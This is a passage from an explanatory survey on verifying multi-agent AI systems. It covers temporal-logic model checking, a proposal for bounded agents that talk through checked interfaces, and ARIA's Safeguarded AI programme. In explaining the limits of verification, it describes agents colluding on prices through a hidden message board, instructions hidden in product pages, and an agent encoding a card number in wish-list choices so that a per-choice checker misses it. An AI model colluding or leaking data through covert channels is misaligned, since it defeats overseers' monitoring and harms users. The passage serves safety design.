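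Operators may also want to know what a group of agents could achieve by working together. Could Ann's and Bob's agents, for instance, guarantee that one of them wins an auction, whatever the other bidders do? Researchers express such questions in alternating-time temporal logic. If every agent can see the whole state, a computer can answer them in time polynomial in the size of the joint model, though that model may be enormous. If agents remember everything they observe but can't see one another's internal states, as is the case with language-model agents, no algorithm can answer every such question. The survey's two multi-agent studies avoid this problem by treating the whole system as one machine.

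Even perfectly enforced rules don't prevent harms they don't cover. A thousand agents could stay within the budget, get every approval and still buy up a region's supply of a medicine. The operator could add a limit on medicine purchases, but somebody would have to anticipate the need for it. Rules about payments also don't stop agents from influencing one another outside the verified software, for instance by agreeing on prices over a hidden message board.

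### Designing systems so that proofs are possible

Developers could build agents that are easier to verify. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing one broadly capable agent with several limited ones that communicate through explicit interfaces. Many harms require several abilities at once. To steal data, for instance, an attacker may need an agent that reads private information, reads untrusted web pages and sends messages to the outside. If no single agent has all three abilities, the attack has to cross an interface, where software can log, check or block it.

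A buyer on the marketplace could use one agent to read sellers' pages and another to pay. The paying agent would see only an item number, a price and an approval. A seller could still hide instructions in a product description, but the instructions couldn't reach the paying agent unless they fit into those three fields.

The proposal turns one large verification problem into many small ones, but agents that each keep their own contract can still together break a limit on the whole population. For example, every buying agent might keep a promise to bid at no more than one step in five, yet they could all bid at the same step. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that without theorems about how contracts combine, "modularity is an engineering heuristic rather than a safety guarantee". The composition methods described earlier provide such theorems, but only when the influence between agents is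 weak or well understood.

Interfaces can also leak information. Suppose an agent can read a 16-digit card number but may only add products from a list of 1,024 to a public wish list. Each choice can carry ten bits, so six choices are enough to encode the card number. A checker that looks at each choice separately would find nothing wrong.

Hyland and colleagues also discuss objections to their proposal. One is that groups of simple agents can be harder to predict than one model. They reply that messages and logs are easier to inspect than a model's internal activity, if the agents use only the official channels. Other objections are that some tasks, such as open-ended research, are hard to divide, and that useful abilities like planning can't always be separated from dangerous ones. A coordinator with access to everything would also recreate the single powerful agent the design is meant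 to avoid, so they want coordinators to have limits too. Their replies are plausible, but they are design principles rather than measured results.

ARIA, the British research agency that co-funds the multi-agent call, supports a broader effort to make verification cheaper. Its Safeguarded AI programme began with a thesis in early 2024 that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In a revised thesis from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that AI progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building verification tools. ARIA also judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and now focuses on making society more resilient.

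The programme aims to have large numbers of AI agents write mathematical models, specifications and proofs. People wouldn't have to trust those agents, because a small, well-tested program would check each proof. Checking a proof can be easy even when finding it is very hard. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where earlier projects produced verified software that withstood sustained attacks, including on a crewed helicopter. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

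Making proofs easier to produce would help a marketplace operator verify the payment software and the code that prevents lost updates, but the operator would still need to find out how likely agents are to respond to a price in different ways. Ammann also recognises that trust in a proof depends on its specification and assumptions, and the programme funds tools to help people examine them. The thesis leaves open how much the approach depends on the AI agents themselves being reliable, and whether developers can expect to keep steering the most advanced models through 2030.
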